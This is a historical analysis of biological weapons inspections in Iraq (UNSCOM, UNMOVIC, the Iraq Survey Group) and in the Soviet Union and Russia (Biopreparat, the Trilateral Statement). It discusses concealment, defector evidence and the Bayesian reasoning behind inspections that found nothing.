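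Inspectors also reacted differently to the same evidence. Some vials in the freezers had no paperwork, or were labelled with the correct bacterium but the wrong catalogue number. Inspectors who had never worked in a laboratory tended to take this as a sign of guilt. Those who had knew that a few errors among hundreds of vials are normal. They asked the staff how the mistake had happened, and if doubts remained, the team could grow a sample to identify the contents.

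Experience could also lead inspectors to overlook weapons work. Yang's team once found a senior scientist handling bacteria at an open bench without a mask or gloves, and a colleague explained that nobody there took precautions for that procedure. Yang warns inspectors against assuming that weapons work requires the safety standards of their own laboratories. Earlier teams had made this assumption at Al Hakam, where they thought the safety equipment was too poor for dangerous organisms, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination.

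At the first four or five sites, Yang's team found all the equipment it expected, and the newcomers became less suspicious. They still checked equipment and studied camera footage to see who entered buildings, but found nothing seriously wrong during their three-month tour. UNSCOM's chemical team estimated that a new inspector took about two months to learn the job, which left only one month of fully useful work.

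### Why Iraq had to demolish Al Hakam

Inspectors had monitored Al Hakam regularly since 1994 as a supposed civilian plant. When Iraq admitted in July 1995 that the plant was a weapons factory, UNSCOM decided that Iraq must destroy it. Resolution 687 required the destruction of weapons facilities, and the monitoring plan was meant for equipment and sites with legitimate uses.

There was also a practical case against keeping Al Hakam open. UNMOVIC found that the conversion of a lawful biological plant was especially hard to detect, because it needed only minor adjustments and the forbidden work lasted only a short time. If Al Hakam had stayed open under monitoring, Iraq would have kept a purpose-built factory and experienced staff, and inspectors would have had to notice any restart in time.

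In May and June 1996, an UNSCOM team supervised Iraq as it blew up the buildings and buried the remains. The growth media bought for the weapons programme and equipment from two other sites that Iraq had used were also destroyed. At one of those sites, the Al Daura vaccine plant, UNSCOM left the buildings standing and only removed the equipment involved and disabled the ventilation system.

UNSCOM made one exception at Al Hakam, agreeing to Iraq's request to keep three industrial chillers for hospitals. Inspectors tagged the chillers, but Iraq later moved one without the required notice and said it was for a factory production line. UNSCOM then had to install a camera to watch that chiller.

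### Monitoring as a deterrent

Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped launch and manage the biological monitoring, concluded in 2022 that it had deterred Iraq from restarting its programme. According to The Trench's summary of her argument, nobody has ever found evidence of forbidden biological activity in Iraq during the monitoring years. She thinks unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors were the most powerful tool, especially when teams lived in the country.

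Searches after the 2003 invasion also found no evidence of a restarted programme, so it is unlikely that Iraq ran a large one that everybody missed. But Iraq would have left the same record if it had decided not to restart for reasons other than monitoring. Comparing the period of full monitoring with the years before and after it helps to separate these explanations.

| | Inspectors in Iraq | New biological weapons work found | Prohibited missile work found |
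|---|---|---|---|
| **1992–1993** | Yes, before full monitoring | None | Hidden projects |
| **1995–1998** | Yes, with full monitoring | None | Purchase of missile gyroscopes |
| **1999–2002** | None until November 2002 | None | Renewed missile work |

No biological weapons work appeared in the four years after the inspectors left, which suggests that monitoring was not the main thing holding Iraq back. But four years may have been too short a test, and Iraq may have expected the inspectors to return. Sanctions were also in force throughout, and Iraq badly wanted them lifted. UNMOVIC's summary says only that inspections combined with sanctions "may have been a deterrent".

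The evidence for missiles is stronger. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq stopped its hidden projects once monitoring was fully running, and resumed prohibited missile work only when inspectors were absent. This account slightly oversimplifies, because UNSCOM had reported that a shipment of gyroscopes for prohibited missiles was on its way to Iraq in 1995, when missile monitors were already living in Baghdad. Iraq first denied involvement, then admitted that it had received some of the gyroscopes.

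UNMOVIC also cites interviews in which Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis said the inspections had deterred them. These interviews are the most direct evidence of motive, but Kamel fled in August 1995, four months after full biological monitoring began, so his testimony is little evidence about the years that followed.

Monitoring probably made it riskier to misuse the factories and laboratories on UNSCOM's list, but it offered much less protection against a small undeclared laboratory. UNSCOM itself wrote that biological monitoring could be "at best a deterrent at sites undergoing inspections". In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001), a former British member of the commission, thought that the search for existing weapons mattered more than monitoring, which often seemed "a futile endeavour", or at least one with little future.

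### Presidential sites, eavesdropping and withdrawal

In 1996 Iraq generally cooperated with routine monitoring but resisted inspections of organisations that UNSCOM suspected of hiding documents and weapons parts. These inspections began in March and included some of the regime's most sensitive bodies, such as the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. In June Iraq refused access to four of six sites, citing national security. Iraq and UNSCOM then agreed on special procedures for sensitive places, but within a month Iraqi officials stopped a team on a road that they said ran through "presidential areas".

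When inspectors got into such sites, they regularly found that files were missing, rooms had been emptied and computers had been wiped. UNSCOM took this as evidence that Iraq was still hiding something. Inspectors, including Yang, visited palaces and other presidential sites in 1998, but by then each such visit had become a political dispute.

Iraq said it was protecting itself from spies. In September 1996 its foreign minister complained that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, rejected the charge as baseless, but it was at least partly true. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and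 the United States for analysis. American monitoring continued intermittently for nearly three years.

This operation had a plausible inspection purpose, because UNSCOM believed that those forces were hiding evidence. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials described the intelligence they received as a byproduct of the search for weapons. But the same radio traffic could help a hostile government find Saddam Hussein. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) cited American and UN sources who said the operation was designed to track his movements. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, denied that UNSCOM had facilitated spying.

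A second allegation was more damaging. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and ran in Iraq, and that the antennas intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about the antennas, and the information had nothing to do with its search for prohibited weapons. The evidence is weaker than for the first allegation, because the US government had confirmed the radio monitoring but refused to comment on the antennas. An American official told CBS News that intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had not been used in efforts to overthrow the Iraqi regime.

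Coe and Vaynman's security requirement describes this danger, since access that helps inspectors can also help an attacker. The danger also made Iraq's behaviour harder to interpret, because a locked door at a palace might have hidden weapons documents or only the president's whereabouts. Some of the governments UNSCOM relied on had their own plans for Iraq, and UNMOVIC later concluded that an inspection body must be completely independent and also look independent.

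The newspapers published these reports only after inspections had ended. During 1998 the Security Council was openly divided, which in Hatt's view made it increasingly hard for UNSCOM to function. In August Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that prohibited weapons remained or declare Iraq disarmed, and it later stopped cooperating altogether. In mid-December Butler reported to the Council that Iraq had not kept its promises and withdrew the inspectors, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Many newspapers later wrote that Saddam Hussein had expelled the inspectors. According to FAIR, a media watchdog, the New York Times made that mistake seven times before it printed a correction in February 2000. UN weapons inspectors did not resume work in Iraq until 27 November 2002.

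## Iraq, 1998 to 2004: why the absence of weapons could not be shown

By the time UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, Iraqi officials had been telling them for more than three years that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons in the summer of 1991. This was largely true, but neither UNSCOM nor its successor, UNMOVIC, could confirm it, because the way Iraq had destroyed the weapons left inspectors very little to check.

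### Weapons destroyed in secret

By Iraq's account, Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction in early July 1991, just after inspections began. Officials later said they had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). Workers destroyed the bombs and warheads and dumped liquid agent on the ground. No inspector watched, and Iraq said it had destroyed most of the paperwork too.

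Inspectors had been able to use suppliers' records for the growth media and check the remaining stock. But only Iraq knew how much agent it had made and how much it had dumped. In January 1999 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it could not present a biological balance because it had "no firm basis for either side".

*Disarming Iraq* (Conetta 2003) collects several reasons from the UN reports to doubt Iraq's production figures. Iraq declared 8,445 litres of anthrax, but its equipment could in theory have produced about three times as much. Iraq submitted documents showing that the equipment had run well below capacity, but one source claimed that Iraq had filled more weapons than it admitted, which would have taken about 7,000 more litres. UNSCOM could not account for about 2,160 kg of growth media, even after Iraq had confessed to using much of its stock for weapons.

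Inspectors could check some of Iraq's claims about destruction by digging up pieces of metal. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time, but UNSCOM and a group of outside experts found that the remains did not fit this account. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some of the warheads after July 1991. Bombs were harder to count. Iraq had made 1,550 of one type and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of them, including the 157 filled with biological agents. About 500 were in too poor a state to count. UNSCOM asked what had happened to the parachute tail sections, because counting them would show the most bombs Iraq could have built. Even a perfect count of tails would not have shown how many bombs had held biological agents.

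The liquid agent was worse still. UNSCOM could confirm that Iraq had destroyed some of it, but not how much.

In August 1998, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either find weapons or declare the country disarmed, which would have shifted the burden of proof to the inspectors. UNSCOM refused, arguing that the risk of a serious error would be high while Iraq controlled the most important information. It also believed that the missing records still existed, because Iraq had often claimed that documents were lost and then produced them. Conetta thought UNSCOM expected too much of any government's bookkeeping. He pointed out that in 2002 American auditors reported that the Pentagon had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits. Even an honest Iraq would have had gaps in its accounts, so the gaps alone could not show whether it was hiding anything.

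### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Kamel, a well-placed witness, had told UNSCOM that the weapons were gone. On 22 August 1995, two weeks after his defection, he spent about three hours in Amman with UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, and two other officials. When they asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, he answered that "nothing remained", according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). He later said the same about chemical weapons and missiles, and said that he himself had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons.

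Kamel had run both the weapons programmes and much of the concealment, so he was in a position to know. He was also willing to reveal things Iraq was still hiding. He said it had kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and that the Special Guards had two missile launchers.

But Kamel's answers were inconsistent. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after the inspectors arrived. When an official replied that UNSCOM had found no traces, he said that the destruction had happened before the inspectors came. He could not remember the details for the warheads, and he had helped to deceive the same inspectors for four years. His statement made it more likely that the weapons were gone, but UNSCOM could not use it to account for them without quantities, dates and places that it could check.

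The note was confidential, and Newsweek did not report Kamel's statements until a few weeks before the 2003 war. By then Vice President Dick Cheney had cited the defection as a reason to doubt inspections, without mentioning Kamel's claim that the weapons were gone.

### UNMOVIC's 111 days

On 7 December 2002, ten days after UNMOVIC's inspections began, Iraq declared that it had done no prohibited work in the nearly four years without inspectors. UNMOVIC noted that this put its inspectors in a harder position than the chemical and missile teams of 1991. Iraq's declarations to those teams were false, but they named stocks and factories the teams could ask about. UNMOVIC had no such leads and had to verify that nothing new existed.

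Access was much better than in the 1990s, and UNMOVIC reported relatively few difficulties getting into sites promptly. Its inspectors could also find violations, at least where Iraq did not hide the equipment. They established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, had flown 183 km in tests, beyond the 150 km limit. Iraq had deployed 75 of these missiles and destroyed 50 under supervision before the inspectors left.

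UNMOVIC's inspectors found only modest growth in civilian biological activity, including one new fermentation plant for alcohol, and no sign of prohibited biological work since 1998. They followed up reports of underground laboratories, using ground-penetrating radar at some sites, and found none of interest. UNMOVIC acknowledged that its teams might have missed a hidden entrance, or that Iraq might have dismantled a facility before they arrived.

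On 6 March 2003 UNMOVIC finished a working document in which it sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do to settle each one. Most of the questions concerned the old programmes. For the years without inspectors, UNMOVIC asked for the names and employment records of people who had worked on weapons, private interviews with them, and the identities of the real suppliers of imported goods. In about 40 cases in the biological field, Iraq had given too little information about the supplier.

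After the invasion, Hans Blix told the Security Council that inspections had not shortened the list of missing items (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council on the thirteenth quarterly report*, 2003). But he warned against concluding that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for". The best remaining evidence was probably the memory of the many people who Iraq said had carried out the destruction in 1991. UNMOVIC had time to interview only a handful before inspections ended on 17 March and its staff left Iraq the next day. Blix thought fear of the regime made every interview less credible.

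### The American estimate and Curveball

US intelligence agencies had reached a very different view before UNMOVIC arrived. In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, they judged that Iraq was researching, producing and weaponising biological agents, and that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. They also stated that Iraq had mobile factories that could evade detection. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented this claim to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

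The claim rested mainly on the account of an Iraqi engineer, known to American intelligence as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence officers interviewed him and passed on what he said, but the CIA could not question him itself until March 2004. It withdrew his reports soon afterwards, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

UNMOVIC could not have known this. Several governments had described the same arrangement to it, usually three large trucks that together formed a small factory. UNMOVIC called their reports "reasonably consistent", but it had no direct access to the sources. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the American information about the trucks had come from Curveball. The agreement between the reports was therefore weak evidence, because reports based on one man's story will agree even if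 the story is false.

The story was also technically plausible. Iraq had told UNSCOM that it seriously considered mobile factories in the late 1980s but rejected them as impractical. UNMOVIC looked for places where such trucks could connect to water and power, and proposed checkpoints backed by helicopters and drones, but the war began before it could set them up.

Curveball's account of mobile weapons factories made a hidden programme seem more likely. It also gave people a reason to discount inspections that found nothing, because an empty building is weak evidence that no mobile factories exist.

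### How much an empty inspection should change minds

Bayes' rule shows how far an observer should revise a belief after new evidence. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a country has a hidden programme, and each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding one that exists. Of 100 such countries, 80 would have a programme and 20 would not. The first round would find 40 of the programmes, the second 20 and the third 10, leaving 10 countries with an undiscovered programme and 20 with none. After three rounds that find nothing, the observer should therefore be 33% sure (10/30) that the country has a programme.

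In general, if the starting belief is p, the detection rate is d and the rounds are independent, the belief after n empty rounds is

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + (1 − p)].

A second observer might also start at 80% but think that a round would find only 10% of hidden programmes. An empty round then rules out only 8 of the 80 cases in which a programme exists, so the belief falls to 72/92, or 78%. This observer would need 20 empty rounds to reach the 33% that the first observer reached after three.

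The rounds also have to be independent. Suppose that half of all hidden programmes are on trucks, and that inspectors who visit buildings miss all of those but find all the rest. The first round still detects 50% of programmes, but a second and third round of the same kind add nothing, because every programme the first round missed is on a truck.

An observer may also be unsure how good the inspectors are. In the last row of the table, the observer considers detection rates of 50% and 10% equally likely.

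| Assumption about the inspections | Belief after one empty round | Belief after three |
|---|---|---|
| **50% detection, independent rounds** | 67% | 33% |
| **50% detection, same blind spot every time** | 67% | 67% |
| **10% detection, independent rounds** | 78% | 74% |
| **Either 50% or 10%, independent rounds** | 74% | 63% |

The empty rounds lead the observer in the last row to think that a programme is less likely, but also that the inspectors are probably bad at finding one if it exists. After three rounds, this observer sees about an 85% chance that the detection rate is the lower one, assuming there is a programme. A sceptic could therefore hear of repeated fruitless searches and, without making a logical error, conclude mainly that Iraq was good at hiding things.

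All four observers start with the same belief and agree on what the inspectors found. They disagree only about how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if one existed, and whether each round of inspections was a new test. The dispute over Iraq in early 2003 was largely about these two questions, although governments also disagreed about how much risk justified a war.

Conetta argued that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no hidden weapons store, which should have increased confidence that Iraq had no large one. If the inspections had been independent, even a 1% chance of detection per inspection would have reduced an 80% belief that such a store existed to almost nothing. Anyone who still believed in a large programme therefore had to assume that the inspections were all likely to miss the same things. To some extent they were, since many were repeat visits to known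 sites.

Both sides could cite Al Hakam, because inspectors had taken years to show that it was a weapons factory but had done so despite Iraq's denials. Blix observed that the long absence of finds could mean either that Iraq had destroyed its weapons or that it had hidden them successfully.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The invasion allowed a much more thorough search. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that looked for Iraq's weapons from 2003, could enter any site, read captured documents and question officials in custody. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, was its last head. The group's key findings, published in 2004 with *Regime Strategic Intent*, contradicted the American estimate on almost every point about biological weapons.

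The group found no direct evidence of military biological work, or plans for any, after 1996. It judged that Iraq had given up the programme because being discovered would have ruined the chance of ending sanctions. Iraq still had the scientists and some civilian equipment, so it could have restarted an elementary programme within weeks or months, but the group found no sign that it was doing so. The group also found no mobile factories. Two trailers captured by American forces in 2003 were almost certainly built to make hydrogen, and the group had "severe doubts" about the source of the mobile-factory story.

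Even with control of the country, the group could not complete the account of what Iraq had destroyed in 1991. It judged that Iraq had destroyed all 25 biological warheads and at least 132 of the 157 bombs, which left up to 25 bombs whose fragments nobody had found. It thought Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk agent too, but could not fully document this. It also recovered some seed cultures that an Iraqi official had kept until 2003, so Kamel's statement that "nothing remained" was not quite right.

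The gaps in the UN's accounts were partly real. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, Iraq had probably produced thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared. A former member of the programme said that some of it was made with about 550 kg of growth medium that Iraq had reported as lost. The inspectors were therefore right to reject Iraq's figures. It was a mistake, made mostly by governments, to treat a false figure for 1990 as a sign of weapons in 2003. The group saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until the war.

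A retrospective in The Conversation concludes that the Survey Group's work bore out the UN inspectors. That is true of large programmes and stockpiles, but neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew about a series of small laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service had run around Baghdad. These laboratories did biological work, including research on poisons for assassinations until the mid-1990s. The Survey Group found no evidence that they had worked on weapons for the army, though it could not establish everything they had done. The sceptics' low detection rate was probably about right for laboratories of that size.

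### Why Iraq did not prove its innocence

According to the Survey Group, Iraq did not do more to show that it had no weapons mainly because Saddam Hussein regarded Iran as his most dangerous enemy. RFE/RL reported Duelfer's conclusion that Saddam had deliberately kept his capabilities ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. He wanted sanctions lifted, but he feared that a clear UN finding that Iraq had disarmed would expose its weakness. Even within Iraq, many senior officers did not know until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons.

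This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of it comes from prisoners who had reason to worry about prosecution, and one of Saddam's closest associates said that Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy. Iraq also repeatedly and officially told the UN that it had no weapons. If Iraq was bluffing, it did so mostly by withholding proof that it had none. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer considered the return of the inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles. But Iraq let them in under threat of invasion, so its consent was weaker evidence than it would have been without that threat.

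Fear inside the government also made Iraq's declarations incomplete. In 1991 staff of the biological programme dumped deactivated anthrax at Radwaniyah, within sight of one of Saddam's palaces and surrounded by the barracks of his special guards. They were afraid to tell the regime, so they left the site out of the account that Iraq gave the UN. The Iraq Survey Group could not establish how many of their superiors knew, but it concluded that the omission had made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account. Even if Saddam had ordered his officials to tell the inspectors everything, they might therefore have given another false declaration. The staff admitted what they had done only several months after the 2003 war had removed the government they feared.

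## The Soviet Union and Russia: inspecting a nuclear power by consent

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, but the Soviet Union had not, so the American and British experts who visited its biological laboratories from January 1991 had only the access that Moscow agreed to give them. The Soviet programme was also far larger. About 500 people had worked on biological weapons in Iraq, whereas Smithson estimates that the Soviet programme employed about 65,000 at 40 to 50 facilities.

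### Weapons work inside a civilian industry

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that did most to create the BWC. According to Smithson, its leaders issued a secret decree in 1971 to start a modern weapons programme and signed the treaty a year later. In *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), the British specialist Christopher Davis writes that Soviet leaders considered the treaty worthless because they did not believe the United States would really give up its own biological weapons.

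In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian research institutes and factories. Many made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export, but Davis estimates that civilian work never took up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The Defence Ministry, which also had its own biological laboratories, funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff.

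Smithson and Davis both put the total at about 65,000 people, including 15,000 in the military laboratories, but they divide the rest differently. Davis assigns at least 50,000 to Biopreparat. Smithson counts about 30,000 there and about 10,000 in agricultural institutes that worked on diseases of crops and livestock, and also includes institutes of the Academy of Sciences and the Health Ministry. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet documents on the programme are still classified, so nobody can check these figures against official records.

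Most employees knew little about the programme. Scientists at the second of four security levels were told that their research would help defend the country against an American weapons programme. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and few people knew everything that went on in their own institute. An inspector could therefore have interviewed many honest employees without learning what the programme was for.

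### Why Western agencies discounted the signs

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) after staff failed to replace an air filter. Yang puts the death toll at 64. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

Smithson reports that within a year the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources. The most important source, a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims, said the symptoms did not fit infection through food or a cut in the skin. Contaminated meat also could not explain why the authorities had bulldozed or resurfaced large parts of a military base.

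The agency was right about where the anthrax came from but wrong about some details. In 1986 it blamed an explosion, and its estimate of the amount released was about 100 times the figure Smithson gives. The leak alone did not prove a breach of the BWC, which allows research on defences. The Soviet Union kept to its story, and other governments did not coordinate a response.

Davis thinks Western governments suffered from "nuclear blindness", a belief that only the size of the explosion matters. After the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, these governments closed intelligence desks and transferred or retired many of the people who understood the subject. Even after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. Many officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not want biological ones.

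American analysts sometimes expected a Soviet programme to look like their own. Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, was the main Soviet site for open-air tests of biological weapons. Aerial photographs showed military buildings and test areas there, but a 1965 report did not classify it as a biological test site, partly because the test grids were small and unlike those at American proving grounds. UNSCOM's inspectors later made a similar mistake at Al Hakam, where they expected weapons work to have better safety equipment than they found.

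By the 1980s American intelligence reports had identified at least seven military facilities and concluded that Soviet scientists were trying to genetically engineer pathogens. The reports' main conclusion was correct, but Doug MacEachin, who headed arms control work at the CIA, later said that they had little credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times".

### What Pasechnik and Alibek added

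In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad (now St Petersburg), defected to Britain. The British microbiologist David Kelly writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States already had an impressive collection of intelligence, but that only Pasechnik's account got the attention of senior policymakers. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Pasechnik's detailed knowledge also helped the two governments choose which sites to visit.

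Ken Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, had been Biopreparat's deputy director and knew much more about the whole organisation. He had also taken part for the Soviet side in the first round of visits, so he could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

American officials were slow to believe Alibek. Smithson recounts that one army scientist dismissed his description of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to accept his account only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the interviews. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he had exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union could produce.

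American experts later got a chance to check part of Alibek's story at Stepnogorsk, a huge Biopreparat factory in Kazakhstan, which became independent in 1991. They visited under a US programme to dismantle Soviet weapons, which later paid for the factory's demolition, and were astonished by how much the factory could produce. The buildings had given little sign from outside of what they contained, so Kazakhstan's cooperation settled questions that satellites and Alibek's word had left open.

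### The first visits, in 1991

In 1990, Gorbachev responded to the accusations by inviting American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The governments then spent months negotiating which sites the experts would see, how long they could stay and what they could record. Soviet officials used the time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. According to Smithson, the Politburo had approved the invitation on the understanding that visitors would see only scrubbed facilities, and Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume afterwards.

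In January 1991 a joint team went to four institutes. Kelly took part in all the visits, and his account is one of the main public sources on them because the teams' reports were still classified when he wrote it. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, officials said similar test chambers were for agricultural projects and enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

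Staff could memorise a story and remove cultures or papers, but they could not easily hide a test chamber built into a laboratory. The visitors noticed that the equipment did not fit the explanations, as inspectors in Iraq did with the air filters at Al Hakam. But they had little opportunity to investigate further, because they could not work with documents, the two sides argued about samples, and the team had no more than 15 members, including interpreters and support staff.

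### What Moscow wanted from the return visits

Gorbachev asked for nothing in return in his original invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to visit Western sites too. Kelly suggests that this reciprocity made it easier to persuade Soviet laboratory directors to admit foreigners. It also drew attention away from Soviet behaviour and gave Moscow a chance to make its own accusations. Britain and the United States had essentially wanted a challenge inspection, in which the accused state does not automatically get to inspect its accuser.

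In December 1991 a Soviet team visited three American military sites and a contractor that made vaccines. It saw old storage bunkers, fermenters and abandoned equipment for filling weapons, left over from the programme that the United States had ended in 1969. The team claimed that the United States was keeping these facilities and equipment in reserve. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Smithson writes that military leaders asked the returning scientists for reports that would help persuade Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, to keep the Soviet weapons programme and conceal it.

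In January 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC, and he promised to end the programme. According to Yang, he cut its funding by 30 per cent and its staff by half. But in its declaration to the other BWC parties that year, Russia claimed the programme had never achieved anything of military significance, and Russian diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat for the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

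### The Trilateral Statement

New information from defectors led Britain and the United States to complain again in August 1992. On 14 September they and Russia issued a joint statement on biological weapons, usually known as the Trilateral Statement. In it, Russia said that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled production lines and closed test facilities. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets, and promised more information about its past programme. Working groups were to discuss further visits, exchanges of scientists and the conversion of weapons facilities to civilian work.

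The first test came in November 1992, when Russia invited American and British observers to its own inquiry into the Leningrad institute. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing improper in the institute's current work, but the observers thought the inquiry was superficial and were unhappy about the research continuing there.

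In May 1993 the parties agreed on rules for managed access. The host had to give a briefing and provide staff authorised to discuss past work, but the rules restricted recordings and samples. Visitors normally gave 24 hours' notice, which was too short for a major clean-up, but Kelly says the Russian government sites were clearly prepared anyway.

The American and British team visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, then Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. It was entitled to only four site visits in this round, so the definition of a site mattered. The facilities at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site and would open the neighbouring buildings only if the team gave up a visit elsewhere.

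Even so, the visitors found evidence of a weapons programme at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. They saw large production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Some laboratories had far stricter containment than their current work required. These findings showed that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC after 1975, but they were much weaker evidence about what Russia was doing in 1994, because Russia could have ended the programme and kept the buildings. Over the three years the teams saw seven different sites, roughly one in six of the total.

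In February and March 1994, Russian experts made return visits to two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, a government animal-disease laboratory in New York State, and Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, was a disused anthrax plant from the Second World War, left standing because of the cost of demolition. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm commercial interests, but they turned much of the American drug industry against inspections.

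The visit to Evans Medical went better. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, but Russia suspected it of making anthrax. Government advisers helped the company prepare, and Kelly says it handled the Russian requests comfortably and showed that it had done nothing prohibited. Managed access could therefore work when the host had nothing to hide and was willing to explain what it did.

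### Why the visits stopped

The visitors never reached the military laboratories, which were the most important sites. Kelly describes Biopreparat as the edge of the programme and says it supplied the programme with expertise and a respectable front. The Trilateral Statement gave the parties access to non-military sites, but they still had to agree on how to visit military ones.

Those talks took place in London and Moscow in 1994. The draft rules included a two-day limit on visits, narrow definitions of a site and a requirement that both sides agree on each visit's objectives. Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their past weapons programmes in April. Russia gave its account only in October, and it fell well short of what Britain and the United States had expected. The parties also could not agree on access to relevant sites in other countries, including the former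 Soviet republics.

The last formal step was a letter in April 1996 from Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Christopher never answered it. Russia had blocked the visits that mattered most, but Western leaders had also lost interest. They had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed, and Smithson argues that they never applied enough political or economic pressure to force Russia to close the programme.

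| | Iraq | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites open to inspectors** | Any site UNSCOM chose, though Iraq often obstructed visits | An agreed number of non-military sites |
| **Evidence from elsewhere** | Foreign suppliers' records and other governments' intelligence | Defectors and satellite images |
| **Who received the findings** | The Security Council, largely in public reports | The American and British governments, in secret |
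| **Pressure to cooperate** | Sanctions on oil exports | Diplomacy |
| **Weapons factories** | Iraq had to demolish Al Hakam | Russia dismantled or converted some facilities, partly for economic reasons |

In both Iraq and Russia, experts on site saw through the cover stories prepared for them. In Iraq, they could return with suppliers' records and ask again while sanctions continued. Doing the same in Russia would have been harder, even with better access, because the Soviet programme relied mainly on domestic equipment and materials. Kelly and his colleagues could only report to their own governments, which could not compel Russia to grant more access or close a laboratory.

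Kelly, who later advised UNSCOM, thought the two cases were also alike in that both governments denied everything until an important defector exposed them. This fits the Soviet Union better than Iraq, which admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected. Kelly also credited the visits with encouraging Yeltsin's admission in 1992, which is plausible, though Yeltsin had other reasons to break with Soviet policy.

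### Russia's laboratories today

The dispute continued after the visits ended. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) reports that in April 2002 the US government declined to certify that Russia was meeting its obligations. The decision held up American aid to reduce the threat from Russia's former weapons complex.

According to Smithson, the United States assessed in 2020 that Russia had kept an offensive programme, and in 2025 that it was "extensively modernizing" old weapons facilities. One of them is a military institute at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, which studied viruses for the Soviet programme. New buildings alone cannot show whether Russia is making weapons, because it could also use them for defensive research. Russia's military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and he presented a new weapons programme only as a possibility.

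According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, Russia says it has no stockpile of biological weapons and does not illegally develop or produce them. Zilinskas notes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, which contradicts Yeltsin's admission. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* records that when the United States repeated its concerns about Russia's compliance with arms control agreements in a 2021 report, a Russian spokeswoman called the report "information noise".

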